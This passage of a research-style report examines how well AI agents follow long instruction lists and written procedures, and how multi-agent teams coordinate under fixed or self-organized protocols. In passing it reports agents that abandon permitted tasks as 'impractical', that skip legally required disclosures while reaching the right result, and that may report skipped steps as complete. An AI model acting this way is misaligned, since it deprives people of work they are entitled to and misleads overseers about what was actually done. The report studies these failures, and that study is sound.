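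Those results went out of date within a year. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that current models included all 500 words, so it had to lengthen the lists. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Some models also failed in new ways. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that the request was impractical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its token allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

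GPT-5.5 did far worse when the rules were of different kinds. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models to write a short text that followed between 1 and 12 rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a certain letter, and using no word longer than eight letters. GPT-5.5 did best, but when given seven rules it satisfied all seven less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

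The tests use different kinds of instructions and count success differently, which explains much of this gap. A model can satisfy an instruction to include a word by writing it once, but a limit on word length applies to every word it writes. Vasileva found that rules about structure lost twice as much of their initial success rate with each added rule as rules about individual words. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them, and would fail under Vasileva's standard, which requires a text to satisfy every rule.

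*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) also measured full compliance with 10 to 160 rules about word counts, required and forbidden words, and exact openings and endings. With 80 rules, none of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, produced a fully compliant answer, whether the rules were in a list, a table or prose.

A claims protocol makes different demands, because only a few of its 200 rules apply at any one step. Even so, *AGENTIF* (2025) found that models almost never followed agent instructions completely when they ran past 6,000 words. *LIFT* (2026) tested newer models and varied how many rules applied to each section of a document. When that number stayed the same, adding rules elsewhere in the document only mildly affected the leading models, though smaller models continued to get worse. A protocol can therefore be long if it is divided well, and the insurer should worry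 less about having 200 rules in total than about a step where 15 apply together.

### Following a whole procedure

Agents at work have to look things up, choose between branches and act in the right order. The τ-bench tests put an agent in the role of a customer service employee. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it, a simulated customer has a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and the agent has access to a database and a written policy on refunds and fees. *CAST* (2026) counts 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A newer version, τ²-bench, adds a telephone company, where customers have to carry out some steps on their own devices. *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes that some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to refuse, so an agent can't do well by granting every request.

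The tests also measure how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts at the same task. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time succeeds on eight in a row only 43% of the time. For an insurer with thousands of similar claims, consistency matters more than a good result on one attempt.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) tested agents on 2,411 tasks based on standard operating procedures that experts had written for 12 fields. Claude 4 Opus had the highest average success rate, 72%, but its results varied greatly between procedures. It registered patients correctly every time but flagged harmful content correctly in only 27% of cases, under a procedure that left some thresholds open to interpretation.

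A model can follow a complicated procedure almost as reliably as a simple one. Nandi and colleagues wrote an easy and a hard version of a procedure for detecting abuse of referral bonuses. The hard version had 28 steps and 12 decision points. Claude 4 Opus got 97% of the easy cases and 96% of the hard ones right, although the hard ones took a third longer. Irrelevant tools reduced accuracy more. On a procedure for labeling video, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 37% of cases with only the six tools it needed, and in 21% with 20 additional tools. These results suggest that copies can handle an intricate protocol if it is precise and leaves out irrelevant options.

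But *SOP-Bench* scores the final answer, and an agent can reach the right answer after skipping steps. Yu and colleagues scored results and procedure separately. They tested seven models on 120 requests each, in fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. The models produced the right result in 69% of runs, but produced it while following all the rules in only 14%. In banking, the figures were 94% and 6%. In one example, an agent files a customer's dispute over a payment correctly, but doesn't tell the customer that the bank needs written confirmation or where to send it, though US rules require both disclosures in such a case. The bank's database would show no error, but the customer might lose a right without knowing it.

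The 14% is uncertain, because an AI judge made many of the decisions, and it agreed with a human expert on only 88% of the runs both examined. Replacing the judge with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, barely changed the result. The seven tested models were not the strongest available in late 2026, and better ones may follow procedures more closely. The gap between results and procedure still matters for coordination, because the skipped steps are often the ones that inform someone else.

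### The arithmetic of long procedures

If a copy carries out each step correctly with probability p, and failures are independent, it completes all n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9%. To complete all 100 steps correctly 99% of the time, it needs 99.99% reliability per step.

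A check after each step can make up for much of this. Suppose that the check catches a failure with probability c, that the copy then repeats the step once, and that the check never rejects correct work. The chance that a step ends up correct rises from p to

p + (1 − p)·c·p.

With p = 0.99, the results for 100 steps are as follows:

| Share of failures the check catches | Success per step | All 100 steps correct |
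|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 37% |
| Half | 99.50% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.89% | 90% |
| All | 99.99% | 99% |

Repeating failed steps adds little work, since only about one step in a hundred fails. Most of the extra work comes from the 100 checks. Allowing more repeats would improve reliability only slightly, because most of the remaining failures are ones the check missed. With a check that catches 90% of failures, even unlimited repeats would raise the chance that all 100 steps succeed only from 89.7% to 90.4%.

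The judge in *CXBench* gives a rough idea of how well a model can check compliance. It caught 89% of the runs an expert considered noncompliant, close to the third row of the table, but it also rejected 15% of the runs the expert accepted. At that rate, a copy would repeat about 15 of every hundred correct steps, with a new chance of error each time. These figures describe whole runs rather than single steps. Yu and colleagues also refined the judge on the same runs, so it might do worse on new ones. Checks in harness code don't have this problem when a program can recognize the error.

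The calculation also assumes that the outcome of a second attempt is independent of the first. If a copy fails because it misreads a rule, it may misread the rule again, and so may any other copy of the same model. If half of all failures recur in this way, even a perfect check with one repeat completes only 60% of the procedures, though it can pass the others to a person. Vasileva's results suggest that this is a real problem, since asking models to correct their own texts, or letting them try five times, allowed them to handle only one or two more rules.

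A harness can also lead a copy through the procedure. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns a written procedure into a program that tracks which step the model is on and shows it the part it needs. The model still interprets what customers write, but it no longer has to keep track of the current step.

### How people compare

Research on surgical checklists shows that people don't follow every step either. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams used it to confirm, for example, that they had the right patient and had counted their sponges. After the hospitals adopted it, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

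The teams still often missed a step. Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the safety steps, and teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the change and 57% after it. If the steps were independent and equally likely to be completed, 57% would correspond to about 91% compliance on each. Even very incomplete compliance may therefore have helped a great deal, although a before-and-after comparison of hospitals can't rule out other causes.

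The benefit was much smaller when a whole region adopted checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the change. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The hospitals may have had less room to improve, since their rates were already low. In an accompanying editorial, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that many teams had not really used the list.

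Copies may also skip items and still report that the work is complete. Unlike the hospitals, though, the insurer can measure compliance from what the copies did instead of relying on the forms they filled in, because its harness can record every message and action.

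## Standard operating procedures in agent frameworks

Most of a coordination protocol deals with exchanges between copies, which tests of a single copy leave out. In 2023, developers began to handle these exchanges by borrowing procedures from human companies. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written protocol that sets out the steps, roles and outputs of a recurring task. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) gave copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 the SOP of a small software company. Their system, also called MetaGPT, was the first prominent attempt of this kind. It is a framework, which is ready-made software for setting up a team of agents.

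### One request through MetaGPT

The user writes a request of a sentence or two, which passes through five roles. Each role is a copy of the same model with its own goal, constraints and tools, and each must produce a particular output. Hong and colleagues include sample documents for a program that shows the red, green and blue values of the color under the mouse pointer.

| Role | Required output | In the sample |
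|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Requirements document | Goals, user stories and a comparison with five existing color pickers |
| Architect | System design | A choice of software libraries, a list of four files, and definitions of how the parts call each other |
| Project manager | Task list | One task for each code file |
| Engineer | Code | The files on the list |
| Tester | Unit tests | Short programs that check parts of the code |

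Each document has a fixed format. The architect's, for example, ends with a section for anything unclear. Hong and colleagues hoped that fixed formats would prevent small talk between agents and keep information from being distorted as it passed from one agent to the next, as in the game of telephone.

Agents publish their documents to a shared message pool, and each role subscribes only to the messages it needs, to avoid irrelevant detail. The architect, for example, follows the requirements document and mostly ignores what the tester writes. The work is sequential in Thompson's sense, and the subscriptions also handle scheduling. An agent starts once every document it depends on has arrived, so nobody has to tell it when to begin.

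The engineer also writes tests, runs the code, compares any errors with the requirements and the design, and tries again, up to three times. Hong and colleagues added this loop because agents that only read the code had missed errors.

Complete documents don't guarantee that the program does what the user asked. The sample task required values that changed as the pointer moved. The one code file the paper prints opens a standard window for choosing a color, and the printed tests check only the starting color and whether the program returns a color it has stored. Another file may have tracked the pointer, but these tests would not have detected its absence.

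### MetaGPT's results in 2023

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on two public benchmarks of short programming problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (427). It solved 85.9% and 87.7% of them at the first attempt, which were records at the time. The paper's HumanEval baseline for GPT-4 alone is 67%, a figure from OpenAI. When Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 alone themselves, it scored 72% with the plain prompt and 81.2% when a program extracted the code from its answers. MetaGPT's run-and-repair loop added 4.2 points to its score. Without the loop, its five roles and their documents scored 81.7%, about the same as one copy of GPT-4. Each HumanEval problem asks for a single function, so there is little to coordinate.

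To test the procedure on larger programs, Hong and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 70 tasks, including small games and data tools. They used seven of the tasks to compare MetaGPT with ChatDev, a framework from the same year. ChatDev also copies a software company, with roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester, but its agents talk instead of filing documents. The work goes through design, coding and testing, and at each step two agents discuss one part of it until they agree on a result. ChatDev's developers call this arrangement a chat chain.

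| Average over seven tasks | ChatDev | MetaGPT without the loop | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the code runs (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Corrections by a person | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Lines of code | 78 | 195 | 251 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |

MetaGPT had most of its lead in working code even without the loop, so the documents may well have helped on these tasks. It used 62% more tokens than ChatDev. Hong and colleagues point out that it used only half as many per line of code, but longer programs score better on that measure. Seven tasks from the developers' own benchmark are also weak evidence.

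Another experiment removed roles on two tasks. An engineer working alone produced code that did not run, which scored 1.0 and needed ten corrections by people. Adding a product manager raised the score to 2.0, and adding an architect as well raised it to 2.5. All four roles together scored 4.0 and needed 2.5 corrections, but cost $1.39, compared with $0.92 for the engineer alone. Because each added role brought both a new document and a new agent, the experiment could not separate their effects. That would have required testing a single agent that wrote all the documents before starting on the code.

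### How agent teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Human experts read 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did during a task. The experts started without a fixed list of failures, named the problems they saw, and revised the definitions until they could apply them consistently. Their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cemri and colleagues then had an AI model apply the definitions to a larger set, for a total of 1,642 traces. The model's agreement with the experts was 0.77.

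The result is a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (16%), not knowing when to stop (12%), disobeying the task's specification (12%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%), not asking for clarification (7%) |
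| Checking the work | 24% | Incorrect checks (9%), missing or incomplete checks (8%), stopping too early (6%) |

In one run, an agent controlling a phone's functions had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor didn't request it, and its login attempts kept failing. In another, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but failed when someone tried to play by the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar lapse in forecasting, where agents late in a sequence gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any real evidence.

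The percentages are less exact than they look, because a model assigned most of the labels. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing agent teams, found that AI judges given the same inputs and definitions can attribute the same failed run to different causes.

### Bad procedures and broken ones

A team can fail because its procedure was wrong or because the agents didn't follow it. These problems need different remedies, but the three groups of failures don't separate them. The "system design" group includes cases where an agent violated its task or role specification, which together make up 13% of all failures. Adding cases where an agent ignored another agent's input or acted against its own reasoning brings the share that looks like poor execution to 28%. Many of the remaining failures could have either cause. For example, a run may go on too long because an agent overlooked the stopping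 rule or because nobody wrote a clear one.

Some failures come from the way agents share a conversation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that act for different people and keep private records. It finds no equivalent among these agents for repeated steps, lost conversation history or restarted conversations, because those failures arise only when agents run in one shared process. These three account for about a fifth of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. Separating the agents creates other problems, including some that can't occur in a team working for a single user.

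Changing the procedure while keeping the same model helps separate their effects. Cemri and colleagues tried this with ChatDev on 32 programming tasks, of which the original version completed 25%. Clearer role descriptions that let only the senior agent end a conversation raised this to 34%. A new structure that sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that every review was satisfied raised it to 41%. On HumanEval, where ChatDev already solved about 90%, the clearer roles added less than one percentage point and the new structure about two. In AG2, another framework, better prompts raised the score on a mathematics test from about 85% to 90%, while a new division of roles added less than a point with GPT-4 but more with the newer GPT-4o.

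The same model did better under better rules, so design faults explain some of ChatDev's failures. Yet the improved versions still failed on most of the 32 tasks. Cemri and colleagues conclude that small repairs are not enough and that such teams need deeper structural changes. But their experiment doesn't rule out that the model was too weak for the tasks under any procedure.

The same SOP can produce much better code with a stronger model. When Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT on five tasks, the code scored 3.8 out of 4 with GPT-4, 2.8 with the older GPT-3.5, and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder, a small open model. The SOP evidently could not make up for a weak model. A procedure can also create new ways for a weak model to fail. *MASLab* (2025), a collection of agent frameworks in one code base, examined AgentVerse, in which a model first has to recruit a set number of agents and list them in an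 exact format. With a model of 14 billion parameters, more than half of AgentVerse's errors on two of three benchmarks were format errors, which left the team without a final answer. Stronger models rarely make such mistakes, so this problem shrinks as models improve.

### One agent in place of the team

MetaGPT's standard operating procedure (SOP) may have supplied know-how that the models of 2023 lacked, such as writing requirements before code and running the code before handing it over. Developers can train these habits into a model, and the SOP would then add little. Alternatively, the SOP may have solved a coordination problem, such as making files written by different agents fit together. That problem would remain however capable each agent became.

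If a team's performance comes from its know-how, one agent following the same steps should do as well. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested this on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning. A single agent played all the roles in one conversation, receiving each role's instructions when that role's turn came. It matched teams built from the same model, at lower cost.

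The paper also gives conditions under which a multi-agent system and a single agent must behave identically. The tools must always return the same output for the same input, the choice of the next role must depend only on the visible text, and the model's output must involve no separate random draws. If the model then receives the same text at each step, it produces the same result whether the operator describes the steps as five agents or as one. Because the copies have identical weights, they are cheap to train, but dividing a task among them adds no new ability.

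Using one agent for every role saves computation because earlier text doesn't have to be reprocessed. Suppose a request is 2,000 tokens long, and each of five roles needs everything written so far and adds 2,000 tokens. Five separate agents process 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, or 30,000 in total. One agent that caches the text it has processed has to process only 10,000 new tokens.

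MetaGPT doesn't quite meet the condition, because its subscription rule hides some messages from each role. A single agent sees everything, which prevents information from being lost at hand-offs, but when it reviews its own work it also sees the reasoning that led to its mistakes. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so they show that one agent can replace several of the same kind, but not whether a strong model still needs the steps.

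In *An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems*, Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5, and harder tasks. They turned 12 Java projects, all started in 2025 after GPT-5's training data ended, into written specifications. GPT-5 tried to build the software alone or as a team. In the team, a planner divided the work into 30 to 54 tasks and assigned them to agents with suitable roles, and each agent passed a summary to the next. One version of the team stopped when the code was written. The other, which ran on ChatDev 2.0, spent up to ten rounds comparing the code with the specification and planning repairs.

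| | GPT-5 alone | Team, fixed sequence | Team with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes that compiled at once | 31% | 22% | 40% |
| Intended behaviors represented in the code | 61% | 55% | 78% |
| Tokens, compared with GPT-5 alone | 1 | 3.5 to 5 times | 2.7 to 3.7 times |

The fixed sequence used several times as many tokens as GPT-5 alone and did worse on both measures, although its code resembled the human developers' code more closely. The hand-offs may have contributed to the worse results. The summaries named only 84% to 91% of the files an agent had changed, though they may have described some of the others without naming them. An error rate of even a few percent adds up over 40 hand-offs, although Donato and colleagues consider the summaries accurate enough.

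The team with review did best overall, and its advantage was larger on bigger projects. GPT-5 alone had only one attempt and no review, so the comparison doesn't show whether the team would beat a single model given the same ten rounds of repair. Part of the gap between the two teams may also come from the platform, since only one of them ran on ChatDev 2.0. No version came close to finishing the larger projects. For the most complex group, the team with review wrote about 1% as many lines as the original programmers. A judge model assessed the intended behaviors by reading the code, so a match doesn't mean that the feature works. The review didn't run a compiler either, although MetaGPT had shown in 2023 that running the code helps.

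The comparisons so far suggest that much of what these SOPs contributed was a good order of work and a check at the end, both of which a single agent can use. MetaGPT's hand-offs exist only because its designers had five agents share a job that one could do in a single session, so some of its documents solve a problem that dividing the work created.

Large tasks can still justify dividing the work among agents. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of agent teams, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that as tasks grow, one agent's prompt has to combine conflicting instructions, and its context window fills with material that most steps don't need. An insurer cannot settle 10,000 storm claims in one session, and several agents working at once can finish sooner than one. Under those conditions, agents need to coordinate, and better models don't remove that need. But the fixed sequences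 in MetaGPT and in the study by Donato and colleagues mostly had one agent wait for another, on projects small enough for a single agent to attempt, so they provide little evidence about work that has to be divided.

### Procedures that people already follow

MetaGPT's protocol is simple by the measures of elaborateness introduced earlier. It has five roles, four main hand-offs and no deadlines, and most of its rules specify what a document must contain. An ordinary software company's protocols are more elaborate, and those used on an aircraft carrier's flight deck are far more elaborate.

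The designers deliberately kept these procedures simple because they wanted to reuse what already worked for people. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) notes that MetaGPT and ChatDev both rely on fixed structures with standard roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. FlowGen, a framework used in the experiments in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), reproduces two familiar ways of running a software project: Waterfall, which finishes each phase before starting the next, and Scrum, which works in short cycles. The planner in the study by Donato and colleagues invented roles for each project, but the cycle of planning, coding and review was also familiar.

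These frameworks test only part of the claim that copies can sustain more elaborate coordination than people. They show that copies can carry out a simplified office procedure, though with many errors in the versions from 2023 to 2025. A stronger test would use a protocol that people find too long or tedious to follow, such as one in which every worker rereads the entire design before each change and records the reason for each departure from it. It would also include a human team doing the same work, which none of these comparisons did.

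## Protocols written in advance compared with teams that organize themselves

Copies that share a task can follow a protocol written in advance, or they can organize themselves by deciding who does what once the work has begun. Self-organization needs no designer and lets agents fit their roles to the task. But deciding uses tokens, and copies that start each task with an empty context window have to decide again every time. A written protocol replaces these repeated decisions with design work done once. If this argument is right, written protocols should do better when the same kind of task recurs, as long as they organize the work at least as well as the agents would have themselves.

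### Four agents with different facts

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, came closest to testing this directly. They gave four copies of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, a set of 65 decisions called HiddenBench. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built this set partly from psychologists' experiments on human groups. Each decision has three options. All four agents receive some facts that favor a wrong option. Each agent also receives facts that the others don't, and the right option is clear only when these are combined. An insurer's agents might all know that one roofing firm is the cheapest and can start tomorrow, while only one agent knows that the firm's license is about to expire and only another knows that its last few roofs leaked.

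The agents post messages on a shared board, but each may open only one message from another agent. An agent can give this reading allowance to another agent. If one agent collects enough allowances, it can read every fact, and the software sends its analysis to the whole group. He et al. call such an agent a hub. In the basic version, the agents must devise this arrangement themselves.

Groups usually write much more than single agents, so a fair comparison has to take the cost into account. He and colleagues divide the number of tokens that a group writes by the average number that one agent writes when it works alone. A group with a cost of 20 agent-runs has written as much as 20 independent agents would. They then ask whether the group beats a majority vote among those 20, and whether it beats the chance that at least one of them is right. If a single agent answers a question correctly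 with probability p, the chance that at least one of n agents does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each agent independently has a 10% chance of solving a task (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one succeeds is 61% for 9 agents and 89% for 21, so a larger team has to meet a higher standard than a smaller one. Independent agents would reach these rates only if someone always picked out the right answer when one of them found it.

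| Organization | Accuracy | Cost in agent-runs |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers of reading allowance | 0.496 | 20.3 |
| Self-organized | 0.677 | 21.3 |
| Self-organized after a planning round | 0.822 | 18.3 |
| Hub designed by the researchers | 0.863 | 11.3 |
| Organization written into the prompt | 0.879 | 9.2 |

The self-organized group's accuracy was below the standard for its cost, about 0.80, while the group with the written prompt exceeded its own standard of about 0.67. The prompt result is only descriptive because He and colleagues obtained it in a separate batch, on 56 of the 65 tasks. But the self-organized group scored 0.690 at a cost of 23.4 on the same 56 tasks, so the choice of tasks explains little of the gap. The designed hub and the self-organized group worked on the same 65 tasks.

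After reading the rules of the exercise, the model wrote the prompt itself and described a hub as the way the group should organize. One copy could therefore work out a good organization before seeing any of the tasks, but four copies acting at once formed a hub in only about a third of their attempts. The four copies seem to have had more trouble agreeing on an organization than understanding which one would work, since a planning round before the reading greatly raised their accuracy.

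Self-organizing groups spent about two-thirds of their tokens on coordination. In the basic version, most of these went on negotiating transfers and the rest on waiting for the hub. Some of the extra token use may come from the rules of the experiment. Agents could not submit an answer before the sixteenth step unless an analysis had arrived, so groups without a hub had to keep going. Groups that had no transfers to negotiate, because they couldn't make any, still used 20.3 agent-runs. This measure also leaves out reading the prompt, which matters more when a protocol is long.

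Practice improved the written organization only when the rules left a real choice. In a harder version, a cap on the allowances prevented any agent from reading everything, so the agents had to relay facts to each other. A prompt written from the rules alone scored 0.732 at a cost of 40.2. After the model revised the prompt over four rounds of 16 practice tasks, it scored 0.840 at a cost of 25.0. In the version that allowed a hub, the same kind of practice did not improve the results.

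A much simpler protocol, in which agents with no limit on reading just forwarded their own facts word for word, did better than any hub. It scored 0.959 at a cost of 6.2. An insurer could use it whenever the relevant facts fit into every copy's context window.

Whether agents organize themselves depends on the model. Of the six models that He and colleagues tested, only Qwen3.8-27B formed hubs often. Another formed them in 4.5% of its attempts, and the other four never did.

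The written organization had an even larger advantage on DocSweep, a set of 128 questions whose answers are spread across more documents than one agent can open. Self-organized groups of four scored 0.200, even though they could plan and claim documents on a shared board before reading. Groups given a prompt that the model had written from the rules scored 0.861. Groups using a design by the researchers, in which three agents read separate shares of the documents and a fourth combined the findings, scored 0.930. All three arrangements used between four and five agent-runs. The self-organized agents had opened many of the same documents as each other, because copies in the same situation tend to make similar choices. He and colleagues kept only questions that this model could rarely answer alone within 12 actions, so the gap might be smaller with other models or questions.

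### How soon a protocol pays for itself

Suppose that a protocol costs C agent-runs to write and saves s agent-runs on each task. It has paid for itself once the number of tasks exceeds

C/s.

On HiddenBench, the written prompt saved about 12 agent-runs per task (21.3 − 9.2), so it would repay a cost of C agent-runs after C/12 tasks. The saving is about 14 if both groups face the same 56 tasks, and 10 for the designed hub. The following examples assume a saving of 12, a price of 5 cents per agent-run and a wage of $50 an hour.

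| How the protocol comes about | Cost in agent-runs | Tasks needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| One copy writes it in a single run | 1 | 1 |
| Copies revise it over 64 practice tasks at 20 agent-runs each | 1,280 | 107 |
| A person works on it for a 40-hour week | 40,000 | 3,333 |

An insurer with 10 million claims a year would reach even the last figure in about three hours, while a firm that handles one unusual claim a month would never reach it.

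These figures don't account for accuracy, which can matter more than token use. On DocSweep, the written prompt saved less than one agent-run per question, but it cut the number of agent-runs per correct answer from about 25 to 5.

For a human team, C would also have to include the effort of teaching its members, but the team would usually remember roles it had worked out once. Copies therefore gain more than people do from writing down how they are organized, partly because they would otherwise forget it.

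A protocol may also fail to save money. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) had a model design, test and improve programs that answer questions through a series of model calls. They compared the cost per correct answer of the best designs with that of simple programs written by people. On two of four sets of questions, the automated design paid for itself after about 15,000 questions. On the other two it never did, because the new programs cost more to run and didn't improve the answers enough to make up for it.

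*MetaAgent* (2025) describes a system that designs one team of agents for each type of task. On a small set of machine-learning and programming tasks, this cost less than designing a new team for every case.

### Assigned work and claimed work

Programming allows a stricter comparison, because a clock and a set of tests can measure the result. Even a perfect division of labor, though, speeds up only those parts of a job that several agents can do at once. Gene Amdahl described this limit for computers in 1967. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, Amdahl's law states that N agents can finish at most

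S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as one. If p is 0.95, no number of agents can make the job more than 20 times faster. If p is 0.5, they can't even double the speed, although they can come close to it. The formula assumes that coordination costs nothing, so real teams should do worse.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write 20 small functions for a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a drawing program. The researchers varied how many of the functions depended on one another, setting p at about 0.9, 0.5 or 0.2. For five agents, the law limits the speedup at these values to about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times. The measured speedups fell in the same order, and teams with highly dependent functions gained almost nothing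 from extra members.

In one experiment, a short program assigned every function beforehand, giving each chain of dependent functions to a single agent. In another, the agents saw the same list of functions but chose which ones to claim.

| Median result | Assigned beforehand | Claimed by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Test failures during the work | 4 | 19 |
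| Delay caused by the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The teams that divided the work themselves were typically slower than one agent working alone. Their members edited the same file at the same time, rewrote functions that another agent had finished, and started on functions whose prerequisites didn't exist yet. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without completing anything. In one run with Gemini 3 Flash, 45% of the replies contributed nothing to the work, because agents were reporting that they were idle or congratulating each other. As self-organizing teams grew, they used more tokens but didn't get faster.

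Fixed assignment did worse when one agent was slow. If an agent stalls, the others can't take over its functions, and any agent that needs them has to wait. Agents that claim their own work can pick up what a slow agent has left. The delay in the table is the difference between the slowest agent's time and the average. For assigned teams, it was longer when many functions depended on one another. Even so, these delays hurt the assigned teams less than conflicts and negotiation hurt the others.

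Both kinds of team had the same list of functions and dependencies, so self-organizing agents only had to decide who would do what. The real gap may be larger than the difference in medians. Runs exceeded the time limit only when agents claimed their own work, and Mieczkowski and colleagues restarted such runs 91 times and left out those that still failed. However, the tasks suited fixed assignment unusually well because the researchers had already specified every function and dependency, so a simple sorting program could divide the work. On most software projects, somebody has to work out that list first, and it changes as the work goes on.

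### A fixed order with free choice of roles

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In the main comparison, 16 agents worked on tasks with several phases, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. In the centralized version, one agent read the task and assigned a role to each of the others, who then worked in parallel. In the other version, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each read all of its predecessors' finished work, then chose its own role or decided not to contribute.

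With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order scored 0.875 and central assignment scored 0.767. The fixed order also scored higher with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

The better version still had a protocol, since it fixed the order in which agents acted and what each agent could read. In a pilot with eight copies of GPT-4.1-mini, the fixed order scored 0.724 and central assignment scored 0.640. Agents with complete freedom scored 0.503, the lowest of the four arrangements. They all chose their roles at the same moment, knowing only which roles they had held on earlier tasks.

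Central assignment in this experiment also differs from a protocol written in advance, because the coordinating agent invents the roles after reading the task. Nobody has had a chance to find flaws in its division of the work by testing it on earlier tasks.

The two versions differ in what agents can see as well as in whether they choose their roles. The sixteenth agent in the fixed order could build on 15 finished contributions, while agents working in parallel couldn't see each other's results. Dochkina attributes much of the advantage to this information. An experiment with assigned roles and the same fixed order would show how much the free choice added. Taking turns is also slow, since 16 agents have to act one after another, while the centralized team needs only two stages.

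A separate test with eight agents compared free and fixed roles more directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, while the weaker GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones. Dochkina concludes that agents benefit from autonomy only above a certain level of ability, and that weaker models need fixed roles. But this conclusion rests on only one weaker model. GLM-5 also did well when it could choose roles in a fixed order, so it may have needed some structure but not necessarily fixed roles.

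The study included more than 20,000 runs, but several features weaken it as evidence. An AI judge graded every answer from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness, and the score is the total divided by 16, so the main result is a difference between 14 points and about 12.3 out of 16. Dochkina acknowledges that AI judges may prefer longer answers, and an answer that 16 agents have added to in turn could well be longer. The tasks were synthetic, and the agents only wrote text. If two parts of a security plan contradicted each other, the team lost points only if the judge noticed, whereas incompatible functions in the programming experiment failed a test. Dochkina was the sole author and had not yet released the data, so other researchers couldn't check the grading.

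### Prescribed roles for a team of game developers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger and less structured job. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based open-world fantasy game for the web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt only told the agents to form teams and work together. Another prescribed teams for programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third appointed one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

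The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, their interfaces were incomprehensible, and they were very hard to learn.

The generation of the model mattered much more for how the agents worked together. Programmers add code to a shared project through pull requests, proposals that someone has to merge into the main version. In teams of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but completed few of them. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their pull requests while also working on shared files.

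This experiment is a weak test of written protocols because all the games were bad, which makes it hard to see whether a better organization helped. The prompts also settled very few of the dependencies. An instruction to form a programming team doesn't specify the parts of the game, how they exchange data, who may change which file, or how to resolve conflicting changes. MetaGPT's architect had to answer some of these questions in writing before anyone wrote code.

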